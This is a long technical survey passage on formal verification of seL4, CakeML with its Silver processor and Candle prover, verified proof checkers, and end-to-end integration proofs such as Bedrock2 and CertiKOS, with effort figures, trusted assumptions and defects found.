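Concurrency would have made the invariants much harder to prove, because other code could run while an invariant was temporarily broken. The verified kernel therefore runs on a single processor core with interrupts mostly off. Long operations, such as deleting an object, check at a few chosen points whether an interrupt is waiting. If so, the kernel stores its progress in the object or in the capability to it, handles the interrupt, and restarts the system call, repeating all the checks on its arguments.

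This design delays interrupts. On a 532 MHz Arm processor, Klein and colleagues calculated a worst-case delay of 481 microseconds and observed 95. They estimated that the delay could fall to about 60 microseconds if the kernel did not have to be verified, because it could then check for interrupts in more places. Verifying each added check would require new invariants, most of which would take a lot of work to prove.

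User programs manage memory. At boot, the kernel gives all free memory to the first user process. A program that wants to create a thread must give the kernel some of its own memory to hold the thread's record. The proof therefore covers the mechanism for converting memory into objects, but not any policy for dividing memory among programs. The kernel has no heap and cannot run out of memory, so one program cannot exhaust another's supply by making system calls.

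Most system calls first check their arguments without changing anything and then carry out an operation that cannot fail. The kernel never has to undo a partly completed operation. The C code also avoids features that would complicate the formal model, such as function pointers and taking the address of a local variable.

These restrictions do little to slow the most important operation, sending a short message between programs. seL4 has a separate, hand-optimised path for it, which took one engineer about five months of work to verify. The proof exposed missing checks in rare cases, and fixing them increased the time for a message from 224 processor cycles to 259. Further work brought it down to 227, compared with 206 for a related kernel, OKL4, whose path was hand-written in assembly. The best unverified version of seL4 took 188.

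### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof assumed that GCC compiled the kernel correctly. Klein and colleagues tried CompCert, which compiled the code after minor changes, but the resulting kernel crashed because its linker scripts relied on GCC behaviour that the C standard does not guarantee. The crash was easy to fix, but the larger problem was that seL4 deliberately violates the standard in places, for instance by converting integers to pointers in page-table code. As they understood CompCert's model of C, this code has undefined behaviour, so CompCert's theorem would not cover it.

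They therefore kept GCC and used translation validation. In the proof assistant HOL4, a tool by Magnus Myreen derives a mathematical function from the machine code of each compiled C function. It uses a model of the Arm instruction set that others had tested extensively against real chips. Other tools convert the derived function and the C model of the same code into graphs in a common language. SMT solvers, programs that decide whether logical formulas about machine words and arrays can be true, then check that the compiled graph refines the C graph. Z3 runs first because it is faster, and Sonolar is used for the goals that Z3 cannot settle. For a loop, the tool looks for points at which the two versions can be matched, and proves by induction that they continue to correspond at those points. In `best`, the top of the loop would be such a point.

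The check can use invariants that the earlier proof established, so it also works where the code departs from the C standard. With GCC 4.5.1 at optimisation level 1, it succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that access the hardware directly. At level 2, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions. Of the rest, 38 either accessed the hardware directly or contained code copied from functions that did, and the tool could not handle the other 14. Choosing level 1 made ordinary system calls between 15% and 27% slower.

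No single proof assistant checks the whole chain from specification to machine code, so the trusted computing base includes the validation tool and both solvers in place of the compiler, the linker and the C parser. Klein and colleagues found no real compiler bugs with the tool, only small differences between how GCC interprets C and how they do.

The binary proof covers 32-bit Arm (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. Heiser's *The seL4 Report* (2022) dates the RISC-V part to May 2021. The seL4 Foundation's proof statement also includes both, but the Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists binary correctness only for 32-bit Arm. On 64-bit Arm and x86, users still have to trust the compiler.

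### Integrity and confidentiality

Two further theorems show that the specification describes a secure kernel, which functional correctness alone does not show. They can be applied to the array of values q that the agent's planning code reads. Suppose inference, planning and a logging program run as separate components. An access-control policy p assigns a label to each component and a separate label to the memory page that holds q, and lists the rights between labels. Inference may write to the page, planning may read it, and the logger has no right to it.

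Let conf(p, s) mean that no component in kernel state s has more authority than p allows, and let s → s′ be one step of the system. If the general invariants hold and p is well formed for the running component, then:

conf(p, s) ∧ s → s′ ⟹ conf(p, s′)

conf(p, s) ∧ s → s′ ⟹ integrity(p, s, s′)

The first line, authority confinement, means that the component cannot acquire rights beyond the policy. The second means that every change from s to s′ is one that p permits the component to make. Together they prevent the logger from changing q, whatever code it runs and however many system calls it makes. A well-formed policy does not give the component complete control over another label, and it gives no label the right to pass capabilities to a different one. The inference code can still write wrong values, because the policy lets it write.

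Confidentiality means that a component cannot obtain information it has no right to read. The theorem compares two runs, because a change in a component's memory during a single run does not show where the information came from. The runs start in states that look the same to component P. If the policy lets the running component send information to P, the states must also look the same to the running component. They may differ everywhere else. After one step from each, the two new states must still look the same to P. If a secret elsewhere in memory could influence P, some pair of states would break this condition.

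Proving confidentiality required changes to the kernel. The original scheduler chose threads by priority across the whole system, so one component could signal to another by being ready to run or not. The developers added a fixed schedule that gives each partition its turn and applies priorities only within a partition. They also had to write a deterministic version of the abstract specification, because confidentiality, unlike integrity, can be lost under refinement. The theorem requires that no partition be able to destroy a resource it shares with another. It also requires all interrupts except the timer's to be disabled, so drivers must poll their devices.

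Until 2026 the schedule was compiled into the kernel. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification, then implemented and verified a way to load schedules at run time. A system can now give its components long time slices while they start up and shorter ones afterwards.

All these theorems assume that the system starts in a state that conforms to the policy. A language called capDL describes the initial objects and capabilities, and an initialiser program creates them at boot. Klein and colleagues proved the initialiser's design correct, but not its C code.

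### Assumptions and defects found

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the theorems apply to a running machine:

- The hand-written assembly code is correct. There are about 340 lines of it on Arm, mainly for entering and leaving the kernel and for direct access to hardware.
- The boot code, about 1,200 lines, leaves the kernel in a correct initial state.
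- The hardware works as the formal model predicts.
- The assembly code manages the caches and the TLB, a store of recent address translations, correctly. The model leaves out both.
- The kernel's own use of virtual memory behaves like plain memory. The developers proved conditions for this but chose the conditions by hand, so they could have missed one.
- Devices that access memory directly (DMA) are absent or do not misbehave, for instance by overwriting the kernel.

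The DMA assumption matters for an agent that runs its network on a graphics processor, which normally exchanges data with main memory by DMA. A faulty driver could make the device overwrite q, even if no program had permission to. A hardware unit called an IOMMU can restrict which memory a device can access, but none of the verified configurations' proofs covers one.

The list is at least complete for the C code. The forum answer *Which code is verified?* explains that Isabelle starts from the kernel's entry points, and that the proof fails unless every C function reachable from them has a proof or an explicit assumption.

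The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in verified code since 2009. Developers have since found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The kernel's own maintainers made this count, and it excludes cases where the code follows a wrong specification. But the pattern resembles CompCert's, where the errors were also outside the proofs. Release 17.0.0, in the second half of 2026, followed an audit of code that the proofs do not cover. It fixed security-relevant problems, and the Foundation thanked the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of them.

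### Timing channels and time protection

The confidentiality theorem covers the information a program can get from memory and registers, but the formal model does not represent time. Suppose a program T holds a secret bit and is written to send it to a program S, although the policy forbids this. To send 1, T reads enough of its own memory to push S's data out of a cache that they share. To send 0, it does nothing. S then times its own reads. Neither program has touched the other's memory, and the theorem still holds.

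Time protection is a set of kernel mechanisms meant to close such channels. Sison sets out Qian Ge and colleagues' principle that the system must either divide each piece of hidden processor state between programs or reset it when switching from one to the next. The kernel can divide large caches by *colouring*. The physical address of a page determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, so the kernel gives T and S pages that map to different parts. It cannot divide the small caches and branch predictors inside each core this way, so it has to flush them at every switch. Because the flush may take longer after some of T's actions than after others, the kernel waits until the worst-case time has passed before it lets S run.

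The wait requires a sound bound on execution time. Klein and colleagues had one for older Arm processors, but Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings that the bound depended on. Heiser (2026) reports in *seL4* that the group has re-established the analysis for open-source 64-bit RISC-V cores.

Ge found that the x86 and Arm processors tested had no instruction for flushing some of this state, so certain channels could not be closed. Software can try to push old data out of a cache by loading other data, but Sison's group found it infeasible to verify this without an exact model of which data the cache replaces. With ETH Zürich, the group has worked on a RISC-V platform that adds the missing hardware support. Its `fence.t` instruction flushes all state inside the core and waits until a set time. The platform's last-level cache has partitions of adjustable size that the kernel can flush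 separately.

In 2026 the proof that seL4 enforces time protection was still under way, and it will hold only on hardware with these features. The group is also working on one-way messages. A receiver can leak information to the sender through the time it takes to accept a message, even if the policy allows data to flow only from sender to receiver. *Where are we with Time Protection?* (Sison, 2026) describes mechanisms meant to prevent this.

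### Person-years and lines of proof

Published figures for the effort range from 2.2 to 25 person-years because they count different things. Klein and colleagues give this breakdown:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Kernel: Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Abstract and executable specifications | 0.5 |
| First refinement, including invariants | 8 |
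| Second refinement, to C | 3 |
| Optimised message path | 0.4 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality, including kernel changes | 3.4 |
| Binary validation | 2 |
| capDL specification and its refinement proof | 2 |

The two refinements make up the 11 person-years that Heiser gives for the original proof. Adding the specifications brings the figure to 11.5, adding the general tools brings it to 20.5, and adding the kernel itself brings it to 22.7. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* rounds the total for design, documentation, implementation and verification to about 25. The rows below the second refinement cover later work and bring the table's total to about 31. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would take 8 person-years, 6 of them for the proof, because the tools and methods already existed.

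In 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C. The proof covered 7,500 of them, leaving out the boot code, and was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of C. It had grown to 480,000 lines by 2014, and Heiser now puts it at well over a million.

Before the main work on the C proof began, tests and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code. The proof found another 144. Most were simple, such as typing errors or misreadings of the executable specification, but many could crash the kernel or create a security hole. In one place the code compared an interrupt number with the null value, although the Arm interrupt controller reports "no interrupt" as 0xFF. The first refinement had already led to about 250 corrections to the two specifications, including missing checks on user input.

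The security proofs took much less effort because they concern the abstract specification, and refinement extends the results to the code. Integrity and authority confinement took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that a direct proof about the C code would have taken at least ten times as much effort. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, about half of which went into making the specification deterministic and repairing the older proofs.

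The work required for a later change depends on how many invariants it affects. A system call that combined several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. Interrupts, Arm page tables and address spaces, all added during development, took several person-months to design and write and 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-verify. Adding a new kind of capability, for replying to messages, changed less than 5% of the code but broke invariants throughout the kernel, and re-verification took about one person-year. A later scheduler removed waiting threads from the queues, so that every queued thread is runnable. Proving this change correct took 9 person-months.

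### What the proofs cover in late 2026

Each architecture needs its own version of many proofs. The table combines the Foundation's list of configurations with the results Proofcraft announced in June and August 2026.

| Processor | C code refines specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary proof | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Both | Yes | Security proofs for hypervisor mode; C proof of the mixed-criticality version |
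| 64-bit Arm (AArch64) | Yes | Both | No | Verified system initialisation; mixed-criticality version |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Both | Yes | Optimised message path; security proofs for the mixed-criticality version |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | Neither | No | Optimised message path; hypervisor mode |

Proofcraft completed the AArch64 confidentiality proof in August 2026. Verification of system initialisation on that architecture has started.

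The mixed-criticality version lets critical and less critical tasks share a processor by limiting the time each can use. In Heiser's example, a network driver may run for 2 microseconds in every 10, which leaves enough time for a control loop to meet its deadline. This version changed much of the kernel's code and interface. The first of its two refinements was ready in January 2022, and Proofcraft completed the functional correctness proof on RISC-V in June 2026. It is due to port the proof to 64-bit Arm next.

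All the completed proofs are for a single core. Verification is under way for a *multikernel*, in which each core runs its own copy of seL4 and applications can still use several cores. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules that project to finish in the third quarter of 2028.

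## CakeML and its verified processor, from 2014

CakeML is a functional programming language whose compiler has a correctness theorem covering the translation from program text to bytes in memory, with the whole proof checked in HOL4. CompCert's theorem ends earlier, at a syntax tree of assembly code, and seL4's binary proof depends on solvers that run outside any proof assistant. CakeML's theorem also applies to the compiler's own executable, whereas CompCert runs as an OCaml program built with an unverified compiler. Kanabar (2023) counted CompCert and CakeML as the only two general-purpose compilers with end-to-end proofs.

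Around 2012, people typically produced verified programs by defining functions in a proof assistant, proving them correct, and then trusting a code generator to turn them into ML or Haskell. The CakeML project began as an objection to this practice. Myreen recounts that he and Scott Owens wanted the generator to prove that its output behaves like the original functions. With Ramana Kumar and Michael Norrish, they went on to build a verified compiler for the generated code. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues presented the first version in *CakeML* in January 2014.

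The language is a large subset of Standard ML, with data types, pattern matching, functions as values, mutable references, exceptions and modules. Its integers can be arbitrarily large, so the test q[i] − q[b] > 0, which could overflow in the C version of `best`, is correct in CakeML. But the runtime then has to do arithmetic on numbers longer than a machine word, and that code needs a proof too.

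### From program text to a typed program

CakeML's grammar is separate from its parser and serves as the parser's specification. Kumar and colleagues proved that any tree the parser returns fits the grammar and has the input's tokens as its leaves. They also proved that if the grammar allows a tree for an input, the parser finds it. Since the parser is deterministic, it follows that the grammar is unambiguous. The proofs then continue through type inference, with no unverified step like CompCert's elaboration.

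CakeML's semantics gives a special error result whenever a program does something meaningless, such as comparing the value `true` with a pattern that belongs to another type. One theorem shows that the type inferencer accepts only programs that the type system allows, and another shows that such programs never produce the error. Every program that passes type inference therefore meets the condition that the source program cannot go wrong, which a C programmer has to prove for each program. An out-of-range array index does not violate this condition, because in ML it raises an exception, which is defined behaviour. Type inference does not check the rest of the specification, so it would still accept a call to `best` with an empty list of actions.

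The 2014 inferencer had no completeness proof, so it might have rejected a well-typed program. That could have inconvenienced a programmer, but it could not have caused a wrong result. Yong Kiam Tan, Owens and Kumar proved completeness in 2015.

### Garbage collection and endless loops

CakeML uses a garbage collector, which finds the data that a program can still reach and reclaims the rest. The first version had two heaps and copied the reachable data from one to the other. After moving an object, the collector must update every pointer to it, but it must not change return addresses on the stack. Kumar and colleagues made each instruction of their intermediate bytecode translate into an even number of bytes of x86 code, so that all code addresses end in a zero bit. CakeML's small integers also end in a zero bit, and the collector skips both.

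Most of CakeML's compiler proofs are forward simulations by induction on a finished run of the source program, so programs that run forever need separate treatment. CompCert uses a measure for this, while CakeML's proof adds a clock to both the source program and the bytecode. Each function call in the source takes one unit from the clock, and a call with the clock at zero ends the run with a timeout. The compiler inserts a `Tick` instruction for each call, which does the same to the bytecode's clock. Every clocked run ends, so the induction works, and it shows that if the source times out from a given clock value, the bytecode does too.

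If the source program runs forever, it times out from every starting clock value, and so does the bytecode. If the bytecode without a clock stopped after 5 ticks, the clocked bytecode could finish from a starting value of 6 without timing out, which is a contradiction. So the bytecode also runs forever. `Tick` produces no machine code, so the proof adds no run-time overhead to the compiled program.

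The first compiler generated slow code, which beat interpreted OCaml on one of four small benchmarks and lost on the other three. Its successor has eight intermediate languages and allocates registers by graph colouring. Myreen puts the speed of its code in the same range as that of code from OCaml's native compiler. The newer compiler targets x86-64, 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, MIPS, RISC-V and Silver, the project's own processor.

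### Proof-producing translation

Someone who wants a verified CakeML program usually starts with a function in HOL4's logic. For the choice of a maximal action, it could look like this, where b is the best index so far, v its value, i the next index and the last argument the list of remaining values:

```
scan b v i []        = b
scan b v i (x :: xs) = if x > v then scan i x (i + 1) xs
                       else scan b v (i + 1) xs
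```

For the values (3, 7, 7, 2), the call scan 0 3 1 [7, 7, 2] gives 1. These are equations about a mathematical function, and one can prove by induction that the result is always the index of a maximum. The project's translator turns them into a CakeML program:

```
fun scan b v i l =
  case l of
    [] => b
  | x :: xs => if x > v then scan i x (i + 1) xs
               else scan b v (i + 1) xs;
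```

The two look nearly the same, but the second is syntax whose behavior depends on CakeML's semantics. The translator therefore also proves a theorem that running the declaration succeeds and binds the name `scan` to a function value. By the same theorem, if that function receives CakeML values that represent b, v, i and a list, it returns a value that represents scan b v i applied to the list. The translator builds this theorem as it builds the code, from small theorems about expressions such as x > v and i + 1.

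The translator has no correctness proof and doesn't need one. If it generated wrong code, the proof would fail in HOL4 and the user would get an error message. This resembles translation validation, except that the evidence is a theorem in the same logic as the rest of the proof chain, so there is no validator to trust.

Hupel and Nipkow noted in *A Verified Compiler from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML* (2018) that users of other proof assistants had to trust this step. They combined a small proof-producing translation with a verified compiler to get from Isabelle/HOL to CakeML. Within HOL4, later versions of the translator can also generate code with mutable state and input and output. Programmers who want exact control over the code can write CakeML by hand and verify it in a program logic, which Armaël Guéneau adapted from an existing one for OCaml during a five-month internship.

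### Compiling the compiler inside HOL4

The compiler is also a function in the logic. HOL4 can evaluate it on a particular program by rewriting with its definition, one inference at a time. The outcome is a theorem of the form

compile(scan_prog) = OK(bytes)

where scan_prog is a complete program built around `scan`, and bytes is a list of actual numbers. This is far slower than running a compiler in the ordinary way, but it lets the proofs combine. The function satisfies the specification, the CakeML program implements the function, and the bytes implement the program. The theorem that results relates the specification to the bytes and does not mention the compiler at all.

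Bootstrapping, in which a compiler compiles itself, applies the same method to a larger function:

1. The developers define `compile` in HOL4's logic and prove it correct.
2. The translator turns `compile` into a CakeML program, compile_prog, with a theorem that the program implements the function.
3. HOL4 evaluates compile(compile_prog) and obtains a theorem that the result is a particular list of bytes.
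4. The compiler's correctness theorem, applied to this one compilation, shows that the bytes implement compile_prog. By step 2, they implement `compile`.

Users can then run the binary at normal speed on their own programs. Its output is what the function `compile` would give, so the theorem from step 1 applies to it. Kumar and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no one had bootstrapped a formally verified compiler before.

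In 2014, the bootstrapped part of CakeML was the core of an interactive system that read a declaration, compiled it, ran it and printed the result. The lexer, printer, garbage collector and big-number library had separate machine-code proofs, and a 30-line C program allocated memory and started the system. The trusted computing base included no compiler except the one for that C program, unless one also counts the compiler that built HOL4. HOL4's soundness depends on a kernel of about 1,000 lines.

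### The out-of-memory clause

CakeML's semantics sets no limit on the size of a list or an integer, but every real machine runs out of memory. In a notation close to that of the earlier sections, with m for the machine's starting state, the compiler theorem is:

compile(S) = OK(bytes) ∧ Safe(S) ∧ installed(bytes, m) ⟹ Beh(m) ⊆ Beh(S) ∪ Early(S)

Early(S) contains the runs that produce the first part of an allowed run's events and then stop with an out-of-memory error. "Installed" means that the bytes are in memory where the program expects them, that certain registers point to the right places, and that calls to outside code, such as reading a file, match the file system model.

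CompCert's theorem has no out-of-memory clause because its memory model lets allocation always succeed. The clause makes CakeML's theorem more realistic, but also weaker than it looks, since a compiler whose programs all stopped immediately with an out-of-memory error would satisfy it. An agent's planner with this kind of guarantee would never choose a wrong action, but it might stop before choosing any.

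In 2020 Alejandro Gómez-Londoño and others published a *space-cost semantics* that can remove the clause for particular programs. It assigns memory use to the source program, and they proved that the compiled code stays within the resulting bounds. If a programmer proves that S always stays within the available heap and stack, the guarantee no longer needs Early(S) and becomes Beh(m) ⊆ Beh(S). A proof that the source program eventually produces its output then also applies to the machine code. For `scan`, the bound would depend on the length of the list and the size of its values. The stack would not grow, because each recursive call is the last thing the function does and CakeML compiles such calls as jumps.

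The bound has to come from a new proof for each program, and the project lists this work as idle.

### The Silver processor

The compiler theorem still assumes that the processor model is accurate and that the operating system loads the program and handles its input and output correctly. In *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019), Lööw, Kumar and colleagues replaced much of this with proofs by building a verified processor for CakeML and running programs on it without an operating system.

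Silver is a simple 32-bit processor that executes one instruction at a time, in order. Its instruction set is defined in HOL4 as a function that takes the machine from one state to the next. Lööw and colleagues refined this function by hand into a description of a circuit, also in HOL4. Unlike the function, the circuit often has to wait for memory, so an instruction takes several clock cycles. Their simulation proof shows that for any number n of instructions, there is a number m of clock cycles after which the circuit's registers and memory match those in the function's state after n instructions. The proof doesn't cover the cycles in between, so they needed a separate lemma to show that nothing visible changes in any cycle after a program has finished.

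A generator then translates the circuit into Verilog, a standard hardware description language, by the same approach as the translator from HOL4 to CakeML. Their small example is a circuit with two parts. One counts incoming pulses, and the other sets a flag called `done` when the count exceeds 10:

```
always_ff @ (posedge clk)
  if (pulse) count <= count + 8'd1;

always_ff @ (posedge clk)
  if (8'd10 < count) done = 1;
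```

Each time it runs, the generator proves that the Verilog program behaves like the HOL4 function. It is easy to prove that the function eventually sets `done` to true if pulses keep arriving, and the generator's theorem implies the same for the Verilog program.

Programs also need system calls. Lööw and colleagues wrote these in Silver machine code and proved each one correct by hand. Standard input is a region of memory filled before the program starts, and output goes to another region, whose contents then appear on a text terminal.

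Their main example counts words. Suppose that the input is at most about 5 MB, that memory initially holds the program, the system calls and the input, and that the memory and the other devices around the processor behave as modelled. Then there is an output that satisfies the word-count specification, and from some clock cycle onwards three things hold:

- The processor has halted.
- The text it has written is a prefix of that output.
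- If the exit code is 0, the text is the whole output.

The theorem still allows the program to run out of memory, in which case it may produce a prefix of the expected output and a different exit code. But the theorem guarantees that the machine stops, which a pure safety property would not.

The theorem about the CakeML compiler running on Silver has the same form, but its specification requires the output to be a textual representation of the machine code that `compile` produces for the input program. Compiling a one-line "hello world" program takes two to three seconds on an Intel processor and about four hours on Silver.

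Lööw and colleagues report that the earlier CLI stack could not run its own verified compilers, and that Verisoft, another earlier stack, lacked some of the pieces needed to run its compiler on its processor. Verisoft's processor was much more advanced than Silver, with pipelining and out-of-order execution, but the tool that translated it into Verilog had not been proved correct.

The proofs for Silver also exposed a flaw in the compiler theorem. The part of "installed" about pointer alignment was inconsistent, so no machine state could satisfy it, and the top-level theorem as published was true but applied to nothing. The repair was easy, but nobody noticed the problem until someone tried to prove the condition for a real target.

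The out-of-memory clause had also hidden a startup problem. CakeML programs made some checks at startup and reported any failure as running out of memory, which the theorem permits. The first programs on Silver failed these checks because the memory layout and startup code were slightly wrong. The new startup code falls back on a valid default configuration and never causes an out-of-memory error.

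### What stays trusted below the Verilog

Silver exists as a configuration for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits users can rewire after manufacture. Several things between the theorem and the running board have no proof:

- The formal semantics of Verilog must agree with the way the manufacturer's synthesis tool, Vivado, reads the language. Lööw and colleagues kept to a small subset whose meaning is uncontroversial.
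- Vivado must translate the Verilog into a correct configuration, and a small printing function must write the Verilog out correctly.
- The FPGA chip, the memory module and the rest of the board must work.
- Handwritten Verilog connects the processor to the board's memory.
- An Arm processor on the same board runs Linux and a Python script, which fills the memory before the start and handles text output.

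The last item reintroduces an unverified operating system alongside the verified processor. Lööw and colleagues say this was a convenience in their laboratory set-up and that simpler equipment could replace it. The list is still shorter than the one for CakeML on an ordinary computer, where one has to trust the operating system, its linker and loader, the model of a commercial instruction set, and the chip's conformity to that model.

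Lööw later wrote and verified a compiler from a subset of Verilog to netlists, which describe a circuit as connected components of a particular FPGA. The compiler does part of what Vivado does. CakeML's *Projects* page now lists the hardware stack as idle, though other groups have joined verified software to different processors.

For a conventional Arm processor, the model can at least come from the manufacturer. In 2022, Kanabar, Anthony Fox and Myreen connected the CakeML compiler's proof to an authoritative specification of the Armv8 instruction set.

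### The Candle theorem prover

Every proof so far has left the proof assistant in the trusted computing base. Candle is a verified version of HOL Light, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, the logic that HOL4 also uses. Provers of this family represent theorems as values of an abstract ML type. Only a small kernel can create these values, so all other code, including proof procedures that users write, has to go through it. A bug in that other code may make a proof fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem as long as the kernel, the type system and the compiler are correct. CakeML supplies proofs for the type system and the compiler, and its developers also proved the logic and the kernel sound.

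Such a prover has to run new ML code while it is running, because users extend it during a session. The second CakeML compiler lost this ability when it moved to ordinary ahead-of-time compilation. *Cakes That Bake Cakes* (2023), by Thomas Sewell, Myreen and colleagues, restored it with a primitive called `Eval`, which compiles and runs new source code while a program is running. Old and new code can call each other and share functions as values. The change affected the whole compiler and its proofs, and Sewell and his colleagues call it an extensive project.

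An extended account of Candle appeared in 2025. Candle's kernel has a verified function for fast computation, which the original HOL Light lacks. HOL4 checked the proof about Candle, so a sceptic still has to trust HOL4 for that proof, but not for each theorem that users later prove in Candle.

### Proof checkers

The project's most active applications are verified checkers for the answers of automated solvers. When a SAT solver finds values that make a formula true, anyone can check them by substitution. When it reports that no such values exist, it has to supply a log of its reasoning. Take these four conditions:

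(x or y), (x or not y), (not x or y), (not x or not y)

A log could consist of two lines, "x" and "contradiction". To check the first line, the checker assumes that x is false. The first condition then requires y to be true and the second requires it to be false, so x must be true. But if x is true, the last two conditions conflict in the same way, so the formula has no solution. Logs for industrial problems can have millions of lines, but each line is a small step of this kind or a more general kind.

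The out-of-memory clause matters little for a checker. If the checker runs out of memory, the user gets no verdict, but the theorem still guarantees that the checker won't approve a wrong answer.

After the SAT checker of 2021, CakeML's publication list includes checkers from 2024 for finding one graph inside another, approximately counting a formula's solutions, and simplifying optimisation problems. Work on pseudo-Boolean optimisation and on neural networks with binary values followed in 2025, and work on graph colouring in 2026. Pseudo-Boolean optimisation means finding the yes-or-no choices that maximise a weighted sum under linear constraints, and some planning problems fit this form. An agent could use an unproved solver to search for a plan and a verified checker to confirm that no better plan exists in the model of the problem, though the model itself would still need to be justified.

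Tan (2025), in *From CakeML to Proof Checking, and Back Again*, writes that these tools provide state-of-the-art guarantees for automated reasoning and that building them has exposed difficulties with CakeML's own tools and workflows.

Other compilers now use CakeML for their later stages and reuse its proofs. PureCake compiles a language similar to Haskell. *Brack* (Lasnier, Yallop and Myreen, 2026) describes a verified compiler for Scheme, and a verified compiler for the verification language Dafny appeared in the same year. Pancake is a small language for device drivers, which run on seL4 as unverified user programs.

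### Effort

Nobody has published a person-year total for CakeML, so its effort can't be compared directly with that of CompCert and seL4. In slides from 2019, Myreen attributes the initial work, from 2012 to 2014, to four people. Four people working full-time for the two years before the compiler was first published would make 8 person-years. The true figure is probably lower, because the project had no funding of its own for several years and people joined out of interest.

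Many more people have since worked on CakeML. Besides the developers currently most active, its home page names four other major developers and 51 contributors, one of them credited for the logo. The publication list has 58 entries from 2012 to 2026. Students and interns made many of the contributions, each adding an optimisation or, in one case, a new garbage collector. These counts cover the language, compiler, provers and applications together, and do not separate proof from programming. On the effort of linking CakeML to Silver, Lööw and colleagues say only that setting up the verified system code took significantly more labour than they had expected.

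## Joining separately verified parts, and errors found where they meet

If someone compiles seL4 with CompCert and runs a CakeML program on the result, the three existing theorems don't combine into one about the whole machine, although each is true. Lööw and colleagues likewise observed in 2019 that people had verified realistic compilers and processors, but not in ways compatible enough for one theorem about running such a compiler on such a processor.

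### Why the theorems do not combine

CompCert's proofs are in Rocq, seL4's main proofs are in Isabelle/HOL, and CakeML's are in HOL4. Rocq's logic is a type theory that differs from the logic of the other two. Isabelle/HOL and HOL4 have nearly the same logic, but neither can check the other's proof files. To use a theorem from one proof assistant in another, someone has to restate it there and then either prove it again or trust a translation.

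A common logic would not be enough, because seL4 and CompCert have different models of C. Let S be the kernel's C code, A its abstract specification and K the compiled kernel. Write Beh₁ for behaviours in seL4's model of C, Beh₂ for behaviours in CompCert's, and Safe₂(S) for the condition that S cannot go wrong in CompCert's model. The two projects then provide:

Beh₁(S) ⊆ Beh(A)

Safe₂(S) ⟹ Beh(K) ⊆ Beh₂(S)

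To conclude that Beh(K) ⊆ Beh(A), one would also have to prove Safe₂(S) and Beh₂(S) ⊆ Beh₁(S). As Klein and colleagues understood CompCert's model, Safe₂(S) is false.

The conflict is about memory. In seL4's model, every machine address holds a byte, and a pointer is just an address. The kernel depends on this when it reads a page table, which records where a program's memory is physically located. An entry packs the location of another table and a few flags into one word. The kernel clears the flags, adds a fixed offset and uses the sum as a pointer. In CompCert's model, a number computed this way doesn't point into any memory block, so the load fails and the program's behavior is undefined.

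CakeML's theorem relies on a file system model, but seL4 has no files. For the theorem to apply to CakeML running on seL4, someone would have to write a file service as a user program and prove that it matches CakeML's model. That proof would also rely on facts about seL4's system calls.

### The Bedrock2 lightbulb and garage-door opener

In the 2023 doctoral thesis *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components*, Erbsen recommends avoiding such mismatches by writing down each interface once in a proof assistant, proving the code on both sides of it, and deriving a theorem that doesn't mention the interface. The thesis grew out of work at MIT on Bedrock2, a C-like language with a program logic and a verified compiler for RISC-V processors. Pointers in Bedrock2 are plain numbers, as they are in seL4's model of C.

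The group's lightbulb, from 2021, switches on and off in response to network packets. Erbsen and colleagues put its application, device drivers, compiler and processor into Rocq as one mathematical object. They built the processor in Kami, a framework for designing and verifying hardware. The theorem assumes that the processor's memory initially holds the compiled program. Any trace of input and output that the processor can then produce is the beginning of a trace of this form:

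```
boot sequence, then any number of:
    receive command b, then set the lamp to b
  | receive an invalid packet
  | find no packet
```

The statement does not depend on the source program, compiler or instruction set, but it is a safety property, so a processor that did nothing would satisfy it.

The proof leaves out the Ethernet card, the tools that turn the Kami design into an FPGA configuration, and the FPGA itself. The system runs only one program and has no operating system. In *The Verified IoT Lightbulb*, Chlipala, Erbsen and Gruetter (2020) report a useful check on the interface between hardware and software. They paired the verified version of each with the mainstream version of the other, and both combinations worked. The proof alone could not have shown that the interface matched ordinary components.

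*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024) verifies the garage-door opener, a server that flips one bit of state when it receives a properly authenticated message. The theorem covers all the software on the machine but stops at machine code, so the processor model is an assumption here. The specification refers only to machine code, network packets and the elliptic-curve mathematics behind the authentication. Rocq's proof checker is the only tool that needs to be trusted.

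This theorem is stronger than the lightbulb's in one respect. Erbsen describes it as showing that the machine code "always eventually" satisfies a condition on its trace. From any point in a run, the machine will reach a later point where everything it has received and sent fits the specification. This rules out both wrong outputs and a server that hangs halfway through a reply. The proof also includes fixed bounds on memory use, so it needs no out-of-memory clause like CakeML's.

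Erbsen and colleagues used different methods for different parts, including computer algebra for some of the cryptography. The parts fit together because they justified every method in Rocq from the same definitions. Gruetter, Bourgeat and Chlipala used a similar approach for a small program that multiplies numbers on processors without a multiply instruction. Their proof covers C-like code and handwritten assembly together, whereas seL4's proofs assume that the kernel's handwritten assembly is correct.

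These results show that one theorem can cover a complete machine, but the machines are tiny. Each runs a single fixed program, so neither has to isolate programs from one another.

### C programs on CertiKOS

William Mansky, Wolf Honoré and Andrew Appel joined two existing systems in 2020. The Verified Software Toolchain (VST) is a program logic for C, and CertiKOS is a verified kernel from Yale. Both use Rocq and CompCert's memory model, which avoids the two obstacles between seL4 and CompCert, but their specifications had different forms. VST describes a program with assertions about the memory it owns, and these assertions can refer to other assertions and to functions. CertiKOS describes a system call as a change from one plain state to another.

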